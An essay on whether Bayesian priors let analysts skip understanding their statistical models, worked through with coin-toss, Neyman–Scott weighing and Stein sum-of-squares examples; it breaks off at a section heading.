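# Frequentist critiques of Bayesian statistics: can a prior stand in for understanding the model?

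## The two schools and the objection

Bayesian and frequentist statistics are the two main schools of statistical inference, which means drawing conclusions from data about the process that produced them. Both use probability theory but disagree about what a probability can describe. For a frequentist, the probability of an outcome is the share of times it would occur if the same process ran again and again. A Bayesian also uses probability to express uncertainty about a fixed but unknown quantity, such as the effect of a drug, and so chooses a probability distribution for that quantity before using the data. Critics have attacked this step since the nineteenth century. Some suspect that Bayesians choose the distribution and then neglect to work out how their statistical model behaves.

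### Seven heads in ten tosses

Efron (2013), in *A 250-Year Argument*, lists three ingredients that both schools use: an unknown parameter, observed data, and a model. A model is a family of probability distributions for the data, indexed by unknown parameters. Suppose someone tosses a coin ten times and gets seven heads. The standard model treats the tosses as independent and gives each the same unknown chance of heads, θ. The only parameter is θ, and each value between 0 and 1 gives a different distribution for the number of heads.

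Under this model the probability of exactly seven heads is 120 θ⁷(1 − θ)³, where 120 is the number of orders in which seven heads and three tails can fall. This expression, treated as a function of θ with the data fixed, is the likelihood. It equals 0.267 at θ = 0.7, 0.117 at θ = 0.5 and 0.009 at θ = 0.3, so a coin with a 70% chance of heads is a little more than twice as likely to produce this result as a fair coin. The likelihood is not a probability distribution for θ, because the area under its curve between 0 and 1 is 1/11 rather than 1.

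To get probabilities for θ, a Bayesian adds a prior, a probability distribution put on θ before the data come in. By Bayes' theorem, the posterior, which is the distribution of θ given the data, is proportional to the prior times the likelihood. The simplest choice is a flat prior, which has the same density at every value of θ and which many people intend to express no information. Martin, Frazier and Robert (2022), in *Computing Bayes*, give the general result that x heads in n tosses turn a flat prior into a Beta(x + 1, n − x + 1) distribution. Seven heads in ten tosses therefore lead to Beta(8, 4), a lopsided distribution that peaks at 0.7 and has a mean of 0.667. The middle 95% of that distribution, from about 0.39 to 0.89, is a 95% credible interval.

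Given the model and the flat prior, there is a 95% probability that this coin's θ lies between 0.39 and 0.89, and an 89% probability that the coin favours heads. Both figures depend on the prior. Someone who has handled many ordinary coins might start from Beta(50, 50), which is tightly concentrated around one half, and would end with a posterior mean of 0.52 from the same seven heads.

A frequentist looks for a procedure that performs well whatever θ is, without putting a distribution on θ. For the coin, the standard "exact" procedure finds the values of θ that would make the observed result too extreme. At θ = 0.35, seven or more heads turn up only 2.5% of the time, and at θ = 0.93, seven or fewer heads are equally rare. The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from about 0.35 to 0.93. The 95% refers to the procedure's coverage, which is the share of its intervals that contain the true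 θ. If many people each tossed a coin ten times and computed an interval this way, at least 95% of their intervals would contain the true θ of the coin, whatever it was. (The share can't be exactly 95% for every coin because the number of heads is a whole number.) A frequentist will not say that the one interval from 0.35 to 0.93 has a 95% probability of containing θ, because it either contains θ or doesn't.

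Frequentists accept Bayes' theorem, which is elementary probability, and they accept priors based on solid records. Efron tells of a physicist who learned from a sonogram that she was expecting twin boys and asked him how likely they were to be identical. Her doctor had said that a third of twin births are identical, which makes the prior odds one to two. Identical twins always share a sex and fraternal twins do so half the time, so the sonogram doubles the odds to even. Frequentists can accept this calculation because the doctor's figure is a frequency. According to Efron, the controversy is over using Bayes' theorem where no such record exists, and scientists working on new questions seldom have one.

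### From Bayes to the computer

The subject began with a problem close to the coin problem. On 23 December 1763 Richard Price read to the Royal Society an essay by his late friend Thomas Bayes, an English minister, on how to infer an event's chance of happening from its past successes and failures. Bayes used a flat prior, although Fienberg (2006) points out in *When Did Bayesian Inference Become “Bayesian”?* that he did not argue from ignorance. He pictured balls thrown on a table, which makes every possible number of successes equally likely. (For ten tosses, each count from zero to ten has probability 1/11, which is also the area under the likelihood.) Pierre-Simon Laplace reached the method independently in 1774 and applied it far more freely, treating all values of the unknown as equally probable when he had no reason to favour any of them. This became ordinary practice under the name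 of inverse probability. Critics including John Venn and later R. A. Fisher objected that the rule contradicts itself, because a prior that is flat for θ is not flat for the square root of θ, and a person ignorant of one is just as ignorant of the other. Inverse probability still kept its theoretical standing until the 1920s. According to Zabell (1989), in *R. A. Fisher on the History of Inverse Probability*, the work of Fisher and then Jerzy Neyman eclipsed it for a quarter of a century. Fisher built a theory of estimation on the likelihood alone, and Neyman supplied confidence intervals and tests with guaranteed error rates.

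The Bayesian revival came in the 1950s, with the American statistician L. J. Savage as a leading figure. Ritov (2025), in *From Thomas Bayes to Big Data*, summarises Savage's best-known argument: anyone who consistently maximises utility behaves as if they had a prior over the states of the world. But outside a few convenient cases, nobody could compute the posterior, and Bayes himself had been unable to evaluate his own formula accurately for large numbers of trials. Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of simulation methods that draw random values from a posterior without needing a formula for it, eventually removed this obstacle. Physicists at Los Alamos published the first such algorithm in 1953. Most statisticians took notice only after a 1990 paper by Alan Gelfand and Adrian Smith, and *A Short History of Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2008) dates the real effect on statistics to the very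 early 1990s. Martin and colleagues observe that simulation gave accurate answers at any sample size while requiring "less analytical input" than Laplace's approximations. This was a large part of the attraction for users, but it is also close to the critics' main objection. Frequentist methods remain more common in many fields and still dominate the life sciences, according to *bayesics* (2026), a paper on a software package for Bayesian analysis.

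### Three claims in one objection

The objection about modelling combines three claims. The first is that Bayesian practice reduces modelling to assigning priors. The second is that frequentists, who have no prior, must work out analytically how the model and the method behave. The third is that statisticians must check their inferences against long-run frequencies, wherever those inferences come from. Critics tend to make these claims together, but each needs different evidence.

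Gelman, himself a Bayesian, set out the complaint about priors in *Objections to Bayesian statistics* (2008). He wrote it in the voice of an imaginary opponent, having first tried it out as an April Fool's blog post, and judged the arguments strong enough to be worth accepting in some settings and refuting in others. The opponent objects that Bayesians offer an "automatic inference engine", when anyone with applied experience knows that different problems need different methods. He also finds it suspicious that, out of infinitely many possible priors, the right one always turns out to be a normal, a gamma or a beta. These families are popular because they keep the algebra short. In the coin example, multiplying a beta prior by the likelihood gives another beta in one line. Gelman adds the worry that a generation of statisticians will know all about the convergence of their simulations and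 nothing about experimental design.

This is limited evidence, since an invented critic shows what people say against Bayesian practice but not how often the practice deserves it. Efron's evidence is firmer. While editing a journal of applied statistics, he estimated that perhaps a quarter of its papers used Bayes' theorem, most of them without genuine prior information. So default priors were common, but his estimate does not show whether the people who used them had skimped on the rest of the model.

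The analytical work that frequentists supposedly cannot avoid is the search for the procedure with the best long-run behaviour. Efron calls this search the central mathematical task of frequentism, and remarks that Bayesians don't need it because Bayes' theorem already gives the ideal answer within their own framework. In the coin example, a flat prior gives a posterior mean of (x + 1)/12 after x heads in ten tosses. Like any other formula based on the tosses, this one has a sampling distribution, which describes how its value would vary if someone repeated the ten tosses. Its average is (10θ + 1)/12, so it leans towards one half. For a coin with θ = 0.7, the average is 0.667. The plain proportion of heads, x/10, has no such bias but varies more from one set of tosses to the next. The flat-prior formula has the lower average squared error when θ lies between about 0.14 and 0.86, and the higher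 one for coins more lopsided than that.

An analyst can apply Bayes' theorem without doing this calculation, and one who skips it may never learn that the flat prior does worse for very lopsided coins. A frequentist who proposed the same formula would have to do the calculation, because they would have no other way to defend it. In practice this obligation is looser, because plenty of researchers get a regression and its confidence intervals from a software package without deriving anything.

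*Bayesian Flame*, a post on the forum LessWrong, presents the demand for long-run checks as a challenge to estimate a hundred unrelated unknowns from a hundred data sets and get ninety of the answers right. Frequentist intervals with 90% coverage do this in the long run, provided the model is correct, whereas the success of Bayesian intervals depends on the priors. The post quotes a comic dialogue by the statistician Larry Wasserman in which a scientist finds that only 3% of his 95% Bayesian intervals contained the truth. His adviser answers, "I guaranteed coherence not coverage!" Coherent probabilities fit together, so that nobody could construct a set of bets against them that is certain to win, but they can still be badly wrong. The demand for long-run checks is independent of the other two claims. A Bayesian who thought hard about the model may still produce intervals that miss too often,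 and someone who understands nothing about the binomial distribution can look up the exact interval for the coin and get its coverage.

In *Frequentist Analogues of Priors and Posteriors*, Schweder and Hjort (2002) argue that a Bayesian who wants results that are unbiased in the frequentist sense has to choose her prior for that purpose. The prior then expresses "an understanding of the model" and no longer any knowledge of the parameter. They ask whether she is still a Bayesian. In the coin example, the beta prior that makes the posterior mean unbiased has a density proportional to 1/(θ(1 − θ)), which grows without limit as θ approaches 0 or 1. A person who has worked out the bias can choose this prior to cancel it, without believing that most coins nearly always land the same way up.

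A prior can record an understanding of the model, but someone has to acquire that understanding first, and on this account they do so by frequentist analysis. Ritov reaches a similar conclusion about problems with thousands of parameters. He grants that some Bayesian procedures work well there, but says that statisticians designed them "with the frequentist analysis in mind" and that their priors cannot represent anyone's beliefs. A Bayesian can fairly reply that how someone arrived at a prior doesn't affect whether it is a good one.

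Efron's comparison of the two schools is partly about temperament. He describes Bayesians as aggressive modellers, who aim for the best performance under one prior that they presume correct, and frequentists as defensive ones, who hope to do reasonably well whatever the truth is. He calls the philosophies "more orthogonal than antithetical" and uses both. *Statistical Compatibility, Refutational Information, and Acceptability* (2026) goes further and treats Bayesian analysis as an extension of frequentist analysis, with the prior as one more assumption added to those both schools make. Frequentists, too, must choose a model from many before computing anything. In *The Interplay of Bayesian and Frequentist Analysis*, Bayarri and Berger (2003) found that the dispute over methods had become muted, but they thought the philosophical debate was far from over and wanted it to continue.

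The coin example gives this view some support, since few decisions would depend on the difference between 0.39 to 0.89 and 0.35 to 0.93. But the intervals are close because the problem is easy, with one parameter and a mild prior, and the two 95% figures still mean different things. In *Dennis Lindley’s “Philosophy of Statistics”* (2012), the philosopher Deborah Mayo objects to the common remark that frequentists and Bayesians end up in the same place. She argues that once people accept it, a preference for frequentist philosophy becomes a matter of taste, with nothing at stake in the foundations.

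## What it means to understand a statistical model

Critics say that frequentists have to understand their models while Bayesians can rely on a prior instead. "Understand" could mean several things. A statistician may know the mechanism that produced the data, as a geneticist knows how parents pass on genes. She may know what the data can reveal under the model, including which unknowns will stay unknown however much data she collects. Or she may know how a procedure performs over repeated use, as in the comparison of the two coin estimates. A person can have any one of these kinds of knowledge without the others. For example, a geneticist may choose an estimator that converges to the wrong number, and a mathematician may prove a procedure optimal under a model that bears no relation to the process that produced the data.

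### Where models come from

Statistical theory has mostly left the study of the mechanism to others. Fisher's *On the Mathematical Foundations of Theoretical Statistics* (1922) divided the work into problems of specification, estimation and distribution. Specification means choosing the model's mathematical form, estimation means choosing a formula for calculating the parameters from a sample, and distribution means working out how the results of that formula vary from sample to sample. In the coin example, an analyst specifies the model by assuming independent tosses with a constant θ, and estimates θ by the proportion of heads. Finding that this proportion has a standard deviation of about 0.145 when θ = 0.7 is part of the distribution problem.

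Fisher called specification "entirely a matter for the practical statistician" and dealt with it in one paragraph. Sometimes, he wrote, the analyst already knows what kind of population the data come from, and sometimes experience suggests a form. Otherwise, he thought, statisticians have to keep to distributions they can work with or have tables for. Gelman's imaginary critic mocks Bayesians for choosing convenient priors, yet Fisher recommended choosing models for much the same reason, provided the analyst can test the choice afterwards. He praised Karl Pearson for devising a large family of curves to fit to data, but thought Pearson's goodness-of-fit test, which checks whether a proposed model matches the observed frequencies, was the more important achievement.

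Lehmann (1990), in *Model Specification*, examined Fisher's and Neyman's views on model specification and read Fisher as denying that there could be a general theory of modelling. Spanos (2006), in *Where do statistical models come from*, finds this reading reasonable but gives more weight to testing. He also quotes a version of Fisher's textbook that says specification is "not arbitrary" and requires an understanding of how the data originated. Fisher (1925), in *Statistical Methods for Research Workers*, defined specification without this remark, so he presumably added it in a later edition.

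Neyman, who had worked on data from genetics, agriculture, epidemiology and astronomy, distinguished explanatory models from interpolatory formulae. Explanatory models describe the mechanism producing the data, while interpolatory formulae are flexible distributions that an analyst picks because they fit. His favourite explanatory model was Mendelian inheritance. Each parent plant carries two copies of a gene and passes on one at random. If both parents have one copy for round seeds and one for wrinkled seeds, and roundness is dominant, a seed is wrinkled only when it gets the wrinkled copy from both parents, which has probability ½ × ½ = ¼. The number of wrinkled seeds among ten is then binomial, like the number of heads in ten tosses, except that here the mechanism also supplies the value of θ. Pearson's curves are interpolatory. An analyst adjusts them until they follow the histogram,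 but a good fit does not explain why the data have that shape.

George Box, who regarded the prior as inseparable from the rest of the model, used the terms mechanistic and empirical for the same distinction. *Foundational Issues in Statistics* (Lehmann, 2012) calls the empirical kind "off-the-shelf". Lehmann considers such models useful for limited purposes like forecasting elections or school enrolments, but warns that people tend to forget their shaky origin once the models enter the literature.

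An analyst who knows the properties of an off-the-shelf model can still learn something about mechanism from it, and Lehmann counted the stock of well-understood models among statistical theory's contributions to modelling. The exponential distribution, for example, is a common model for lifetimes, in which the chance of surviving beyond time t is e^(−λt). For something that has already lasted s hours, the chance of lasting t more is e^(−λ(s+t)) / e^(−λs), which is e^(−λt) again. The exponential distribution therefore implies no ageing, and no other continuous distribution has this property. If light bulbs had exponential lifetimes with a mean of 1,000 hours, a bulb would have a 61% chance of lasting another 500 hours whether it was new or had been burning for a year. An analyst who knows that filaments wear out can reject this model without any lifetime data.

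The Poisson distribution, the usual model for counts, assumes that events occur independently of one another, so it fails when they come in clusters. Suppose that insects lay eggs in batches of four, scattered at random over a field with an average of one batch per plot, and that all the larvae hatch and stay where they are. The average plot has four larvae. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the standard deviation would be 2 and fewer than 2% of plots would have no larvae. The actual standard deviation is 4, and 37% of plots have none. A researcher who used the Poisson model to compare sprayed and unsprayed plots would mistake much of the chance variation for an effect of the spray. Neyman found the Poisson model unsuitable in his own work on insecticides and concluded that he had to adapt the theory, since he could not change the conditions in the field.

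A model can fit the data perfectly without identifying the mechanism that produced them. Neyman drew attention to a finding by the mathematician George Pólya that two very different mechanisms can produce identical distributions. Accident counts are the standard illustration. Some workers may be more accident-prone than others from the start, or all may start alike and become more likely to have another accident each time they have one. Under suitable assumptions, both accounts give the same distribution (the negative binomial) for the number of accidents per worker in a year. A manager with only those yearly counts cannot tell which account is right, and so cannot tell whether to screen recruits or look after people who have just been hurt.

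Spanos distinguishes between statistical models and structural or substantive ones. A statistical model is a set of probability assumptions under which the observed data would be typical, and the analyst can test it without knowing anything about the subject. A structural model describes the phenomenon itself. Kepler's first law is an example of a statistical model that can be adequate before anyone explains the mechanism. Under this law, planets move in ellipses, which amounts to a straight-line relation between the inverse of a planet's distance from the sun and the cosine of its angle. Spanos fitted the line to Kepler's 28 observations of Mars, published in 1609, and found that the model passed his tests of its assumptions. More than sixty years after Kepler, Newton's theory of gravitation explained the coefficients in terms of the sun's mass and the gravitational constant. Spanos argues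 that researchers need a sound statistical description before they can test a theory of the mechanism.

### The Neyman–Scott problem

An analyst can have the right model and still get the wrong answer. Suppose a laboratory weighs each of n objects twice to learn how accurate its scale is. Object i has true weight μᵢ, and the scale adds an independent normal error with mean zero and variance σ² to every reading. Assume this model is exactly right. The laboratory wants to estimate σ², so the n true weights are nuisance parameters, unknowns that the model needs but the analyst does not want to learn about.

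Neyman and Scott's *Consistent Estimates Based on Partially Consistent Observations* (1948) showed that maximum likelihood can fail in such problems. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameter values that maximize the likelihood. Fisher had concluded that it could provide an efficient estimate "in all cases", meaning one that converges to the truth with the smallest possible variance in large samples. He placed inconsistent estimates, which converge to a wrong value, "outside the pale of decent usage".

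To see the failure, let dᵢ be the difference between the two readings of object i and mᵢ their average. One reading lies dᵢ/2 above the average and the other dᵢ/2 below it, so their squared distances from any candidate weight μᵢ add up to dᵢ²/2 + 2(mᵢ − μᵢ)². Let W be the total of dᵢ²/2 over all the objects. The likelihood is then proportional to

σ^(−2n) × exp{−[W + 2Σ(mᵢ − μᵢ)²] / 2σ²}.

Whatever σ is, the likelihood is largest when each μᵢ equals mᵢ. That leaves σ^(−2n) exp(−W/2σ²), which is largest at σ² = W/2n. But dᵢ is the difference between two independent errors, so its variance is 2σ² and the average value of dᵢ²/2 is σ². As the number of objects grows, W/n approaches σ², so the maximum likelihood estimate W/2n approaches σ²/2.

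Suppose the true variance is 4 and the laboratory gets W = 400 from a hundred objects, which is the expected value. Its estimate is then 2, and weighing ten thousand more objects would only make it surer of that figure. The estimate is too low because each fitted weight mᵢ comes from the same two readings as the errors, and so lies closer to them than the true weight does. With k readings per object, the estimate settles on (k − 1)/k of the true variance, which is 80% for five readings and 95% for twenty. The same thing happens in an ordinary sample with a single mean, where maximum likelihood divides by n instead of n − 1, but there it hardly matters. Zhang (2026), in *An entropy-adjusted invariant likelihood for incidental parameters*, points out that household and firm surveys often follow thousands of units over only a few periods, so economists regularly meet the serious version of the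 problem.

Working with the differences solves the problem, because the unknown weight cancels out of each one. The quantity dᵢ/√2 is normal with mean zero and variance σ². The likelihood for n such quantities is σ^(−n) exp(−W/2σ²), which is largest at σ² = W/n, so the laboratory's estimate is now 4.

Spanos (2013), in *Revisiting the Neyman-Scott model*, works through the same calculation and argues that the fault lies with an ill-defined model, because maximum likelihood was never meant for models in which the number of parameters grows with the sample. He thinks the wrong limit should count in the method's favour, as a warning that the analyst has spread the information over too many parameters. "Ill-defined" seems too strong for a description of weighing things twice, when the same data contain a good estimate of σ². There is also no warning unless someone works out the limit, because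 the likelihood has a clear maximum and the number 2 doesn't look suspicious.

Taking differences also discards information about the direction of the errors. If the scale's errors are lopsided, with large overestimates more common than large underestimates, the difference between two independent errors is still symmetric, so the differences cannot show which way the errors lean. Zhang shows that a third reading per object makes it possible to recover the direction. He also shows that with two readings and no restriction on the true weights, no test for the direction is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, however many objects there are. An analyst who wants to know the direction, whether Bayesian or frequentist, needs to know this before collecting the data.

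### The same problem with priors

A Bayesian can average over the unknown weights instead of choosing the best value for each. With a flat prior on μᵢ, integrating exp{−(mᵢ − μᵢ)²/σ²} over all values of μᵢ gives σ√π. Each of the n objects contributes one such factor of σ, which turns σ^(−2n) into σ^(−n). The result is σ^(−n) exp(−W/2σ²), the likelihood of the differences. If the prior on σ is proportional to 1/σ, the posterior density of σ is proportional to σ^(−n−1) exp(−W/2σ²). The posterior mean of σ² is then W/(n − 2), which is 4.08 for the laboratory and approaches the true variance as n grows.

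Another default prior brings the error back. The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a general rule to answer the old objection that whether a prior is flat depends on how one writes the parameter. The Jeffreys prior is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves, on average, at the true parameter value. With several parameters, it is proportional to the square root of the determinant of the information matrix. For one toss of the coin the information is 1/[θ(1 − θ)], so the prior is Beta(½, ½), and seven heads in ten tosses give a posterior mean of 0.682. If one analyst applies the rule to θ and another applies it to the square root of θ, they will always reach equivalent posteriors.

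In the weighing problem, two readings give each μᵢ an information of 2/σ², and all 2n readings give σ an information of 4n/σ². The information matrix is diagonal, so its determinant is (2/σ²)ⁿ × 4n/σ², and the square root is proportional to σ^(−n−1). Using this as the prior and multiplying by the averaged likelihood, σ^(−n) exp(−W/2σ²), gives a posterior density proportional to σ^(−2n−1) exp(−W/2σ²). The posterior mean of σ² is then W/(2n − 2), or 2.02 for the laboratory, and it approaches half the true variance as n grows. Ghosh (2011), in *Objective Priors*, derives the result for any number of readings per object.

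| Method | Power of σ multiplying exp(−W/2σ²) | Estimate from 100 pairs (true value 4) | Limit with many pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood, all readings | −2n | 2.00 | σ²/2 |
| Maximum likelihood, differences | −n | 4.00 | σ² |
| Flat priors on the weights, 1/σ on σ | −n − 1 | 4.08 | σ² |
| Joint Jeffreys prior | −2n − 1 | 2.02 | σ²/2 |

The Jeffreys analysis also overstates its accuracy. Its 95% credible interval for σ² runs from 1.66 to 2.46, well below the true value of 4. With the prior 1/σ, the interval is 3.09 to 5.39. For a hundred objects, the joint Jeffreys prior is proportional to σ^(−101), so its density at σ = 1.41 is more than a thousand trillion times its density at the true value of 2. The prior also changes with the number of objects, although the number of things someone plans to weigh should not affect their opinion of the scale.

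A Bayesian can therefore reply that a default rule caused the failure, not Bayes' theorem. If the priors on the weights stay flat, any fixed, reasonable prior on σ gives a posterior that converges to the right variance. Ghosh notes that Jeffreys himself recommended priors other than the one from his general rule for models with an unknown centre and spread. According to Kass and Wasserman (1996), in *The Selection of Prior Distributions by Formal Rules*, Jeffreys moved away from the idea that one prior uniquely represents ignorance and towards choosing priors by convention. They consider it dangerous to trust any default when the sample is small relative to the number of parameters, as it is with two readings per object.

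Reference priors, a later refinement by José Bernardo and James Berger, do give the right answer here. The analyst first chooses the parameter she wants to learn about, then finds the prior for which the data will, on average, change her beliefs about that parameter the most. For the weighing problem, this gives flat priors on the weights and a prior proportional to 1/σ on σ. The method works because the analyst has to distinguish σ from the nuisance parameters, as a frequentist must before taking differences.

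### Who has to do the analysis

This example counts against the claim that frequentists must analyse their models and Bayesians need not. Each school has a standard method that converges to half the true variance and another that works. The two successful methods rest on the same function of σ. Maximum likelihood can be applied as mechanically as any default prior, and someone who relied on Fisher's general claim about it would have had no reason to look further.

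A frequentist or a Bayesian will find the error by studying the sampling distribution of the estimate. A Bayesian can also find it by asking whether she believes the prior. But she has to write the prior down and examine it, and it may not be easy to see what a prior on a hundred parameters implies.

Harder problems need more analysis under either approach. *J. K. Ghosh's contribution to statistics (2008)*, a survey of Ghosh's work, describes the correction to maximum likelihood as easy in the normal case and hard to identify in general. One frequentist approach is to adjust the likelihood after maximising over the nuisance parameters. In *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026), the adjustment for this problem adds log σ to the log-likelihood for each object. For pairs, this changes the power of σ from −2n to −n, giving the same likelihood as taking differences.

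Bayesians have had to do similar work. The flat priors on the weights succeed because each weight adds a constant to both of its readings. Zhang shows that when each observation also depends on the previous one through an unknown coefficient, the same flat averaging leaves a bias. *Robust Priors in Nonlinear Panel Models with Individual and Time Effects* (2026) uses priors to remove bias of this general kind. An analyst can build such a prior only after working out the bias, as with the prior that makes the coin estimate unbiased.

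Knowledge of mechanism isn't exclusive to either school. Much frequentist work uses interpolatory formulae, which describe the data without explaining the mechanism behind them, and most of the regressions that researchers run are of this kind. Lehmann concluded that "in practice neither side very often lives up to its principles", because researchers so often use ready-made models and priors. Efron's calculation about the twins is Bayesian, and it is also mechanistic because the doubling of the odds comes from the biology of twinning.

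Pharmacologists who model how the body handles a drug often use Bayesian methods, and their parameters stand for physical quantities. In the simplest model, an injected dose D mixes instantly through a volume V of fluid, and the body removes the drug from C litres of that fluid every hour. The concentration after t hours is (D/V) × e^(−Ct/V). The analyst can base a prior for V on measurements of people of similar size, so the prior expresses physiological knowledge.

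But knowing the mechanism doesn't guarantee that the data can determine its parameters. Suppose a patient gets 100 mg of a drug, and a single blood sample ten hours later contains 0.92 mg per litre. A volume of 40 litres with a clearance of 4 litres an hour fits this result, and so does a volume of 20 litres with a clearance of 3.39. The drug's half-life is 6.9 hours in the first case and 4.1 in the second, which could change how often the patient should take it. A frequentist who tries to maximise the likelihood discovers at once that there is no single best estimate, because a whole curve of values fits equally well. A Bayesian with a prior on volume and clearance gets a posterior with a definite mean, and has to compare it with the prior to see that one sample could not determine both.

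## What a prior states and what it can conceal

How far to trust the pharmacologist's posterior depends on where her prior came from, which the prior's formula doesn't show. Beta(50, 50), the prior for someone who has handled many ordinary coins, could be a hunch, but it is also exactly the posterior of someone who started with a flat prior and saw 49 heads in 98 tosses.

### What priors are for

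In the textbook account, a prior states a belief. José Bernardo, who originated reference priors, calls probability a measure of personal belief in *Non-informative priors do not exist*, a conversation published by Irony and Singpurwalla (1997). A prior can also bring earlier data into a new analysis, as the doctor's figure for identical twins did. In his blog post *Philosophy of Bayesian statistics* (2012), Gelman prefers a distribution that summarises existing scientific knowledge, whether or not it matches anyone's personal belief.

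Other priors stabilise an estimate. If a coin lands tails ten times in a row, the proportion of heads is 0, but few people would conclude that the coin can never land heads. A flat prior gives an estimate of 1/12. Another of Gelman's posts, *What is a prior distribution* (2012), describes informative priors as a form of smoothing. Frequentists also smooth, for example with the lasso, a popular regression method that penalises large coefficients and sets many of them to exactly zero. Gelman and Hennig (2015) point out in *Beyond subjective and objective in statistics* that this encodes an outside assumption that most of the coefficients are zero or close to it. Tibshirani, who devised the lasso, defends such assumptions mainly because they make results easier to compute and interpret, not because he believes them.

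Default priors let an analyst proceed without prior knowledge. Kass and Wasserman observed that most Bayesian analyses relied on them, even though the dominant Bayesian philosophy held that priors should express personal opinion. *Reference Analysis*, an account of Bernardo's method, proposes its priors as consensus standards for scientific communication and denies that they describe anyone's beliefs.

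Critics object to some of these four uses more than others. In March 2025 the statistician Norm Matloff and the biostatistician Frank Harrell argued on X about priors, and Matloff later compiled the thread as *Debate between N. Matloff and F. Harrell on Bayesian vs. frequentist Analysis*. Matloff accepts a prior that the analyst knows to be true. If earlier data justify it, he says, the analysis is frequentist anyway. He objects to priors based on feelings, because researchers can use data to check frequentist assumptions but cannot check feelings. He doesn't mind private investors using their feelings, but he wants feelings kept out of medical research because it affects the public. Harrell called the objectivity of frequentist methods an old illusion.

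Another participant suggested trying several priors to see whether the conclusion changes. Matloff answered that if it doesn't, the analyst has more or less the frequentist result, and if it does, nobody can say which prior is right. But the comparison can still be useful, because if two reasonable priors gave the pharmacologist very different estimates of the half-life, she would know she needed a second blood sample.

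Matloff objects to priors that report belief. The complaint that priors replace modelling applies more to default priors, because someone can use a default while knowing nothing about the subject. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland (2010), in *The Need for Syncretism in Applied Statistics*, mocks this habit as "please don't bother me with the science" Bayes. Frequentists have less reason to object to smoothing, since they do it themselves.

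### Five-to-one odds from a weak result

In *What's wrong with Bayes*, Gelman shows what a default prior can do with a single parameter, using a study that estimates an effect as 1 with a standard error of 1. A study of a treatment with no effect would often produce an estimate this far from zero. With a flat prior, the posterior for the effect is normal with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. It puts 84% of its probability above zero, so the odds that the effect is positive are more than five to one. Gelman thinks that anyone who regularly offered such odds on results like this would soon go bankrupt.

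A flat prior is weak in that it does not pull the estimate towards any value, but Gelman also calls it "really strong" because it treats enormous effects as no less likely than small ones. In *The general problem I have with noninformatively-derived Bayesian probabilities* (2015), he cites Greenland and Charles Poole's point that effects in epidemiology usually lie between −1 and 1 on the log-odds scale, so an exposure rarely multiplies or divides the odds of disease by more than 2.7. A common vague prior, the normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10, implies a 92% probability that the effect lies outside this range.

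A normal prior with a standard deviation of 0.5 matches Greenland and Poole's range, since it puts about 95% of its probability between −1 and 1. If the estimate is again 1 with a standard error of 1, the posterior mean falls to 0.2 and the probability of a positive effect to 67%, or odds of two to one. Suppose true effects in a field follow this prior, and someone bets five dollars to win one that the effect is positive each time a study gives this estimate. They lose an average of 96 cents per bet.

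A flat prior is sometimes reasonable. One reader of Gelman's post imagined an object that looks about an inch long and measures one inch plus one standard error on a precise gauge. The naked eye is thousands of times less accurate than the gauge, so any sensible prior is nearly flat over the relevant range, and five to one are fair odds that the object is longer than an inch. The calculation is the same as before, but the analyst has different prior knowledge about the quantity.

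Frequentists who avoid priors can make a similar mistake. For the same study, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from −0.96 to 2.96, the same as the flat-prior credible interval. A researcher who concludes that this particular effect has a 95% probability of lying in that interval is using a flat prior without saying so. Gelman's complaint applies to these researchers too.

### A hundred means and one sum

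A prior that looks harmless for each parameter can be badly wrong about a combination of them. The standard example comes from a 1959 paper by Charles Stein. Each of 100 observations, x₁ to x₁₀₀, is normal with variance 1 and its own unknown mean μᵢ. The researcher wants to estimate the sum of the squared means, T = Σμᵢ², a measure of their total signal.

With flat priors, the posterior for each μᵢ is normal with mean xᵢ and variance 1. *Covariant priors and model uncertainty* (2015) gives μᵢ² a posterior mean of xᵢ² + 1 and a posterior variance of 2 + 4xᵢ². The posterior for T therefore has mean S + 100 and variance 200 + 4S, where S is the sum of the squared observations.

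Suppose every true mean is zero, so T = 0. Each xᵢ² then has an expected value of 1, so S is close to 100. The posterior for T has a mean of about 200 and a standard deviation of √600, or about 24.5. It gives a 95% probability that T is greater than about 161. The simple frequentist estimate is S − 100, whose expected value is T whatever the true means are. Here it is close to 0, with a standard deviation of about 14.

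Random variation makes xᵢ² larger than μᵢ² by 1 on average. The simple estimate corrects for this by subtracting 1, but the flat-prior posterior mean adds another 1, for an average excess of 2 per observation and 200 in all. The intervals for the individual means are still reliable, and about 95 of the 100 will contain the true value of zero.

The problem also arises when T is larger than zero, so it isn't only that zero is the smallest possible value of T and any positive lower limit is bound to miss it. *Default Bayesian analysis with global-local shrinkage priors* (Bhadra, Datta and colleagues, 2015) revisits a case Efron discussed in 1973, in which the squares add up to 200. The simple estimate is 100 with a standard deviation of about 25, while a very wide prior on each mean gives a posterior mean of 300. If T really is 100, S will be about 200, give or take 25, and the posterior's lower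 95% limit will fall below 100 only if S is less than about 30, which practically never happens.

More observations make the problem worse if the means stay about the same size, because the excess grows in proportion to the number of observations, but the posterior standard deviation grows only with the square root of that number. Liu and Wasserman (2014), in *Bayesian Inference*, state Stein's result that the coverage of the 95% posterior set for T tends to zero.

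### What the wide prior implies

Someone who chooses a wide prior for each mean may not realise that it implies a strong opinion about T, the sum of the squared means. Suppose there are 100 means, each with a normal prior centred on zero with a standard deviation of 10. Each μᵢ² then averages 100, so T has a prior mean of 10,000 and a standard deviation of about 1,400. The prior probability that T is below 200 is less than one in 10⁶⁴.

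A flat prior is even more extreme. In 100 dimensions, far more combinations of means have a large sum of squares than a small one, and the implied prior density of T is proportional to T⁴⁹. Doubling T multiplies the density by more than 500 trillion. The data pull the posterior toward much smaller values of T, but not far enough.

If the true means had a standard deviation of about 10, the flat prior would do little harm, because T would be near 10,000 and an excess of 200 would be only 2%. The wide prior is therefore reasonable for some sets of means, but it is wrong for a set in which all of them are close to zero. The observations show which case applies, because they would scatter about ten times as widely if the means had a standard deviation of 10 as they would if every mean were zero.

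The normal prior has this problem even though it is proper (its total probability is 1, unlike that of a flat prior over an unlimited range). With a standard deviation of 10, it lowers the posterior mean only from 200 to 197. In his conversation with Irony and Singpurwalla, Bernardo likewise says that proper approximations to a bad flat prior usually have the same faults.

### The Bayesian repairs

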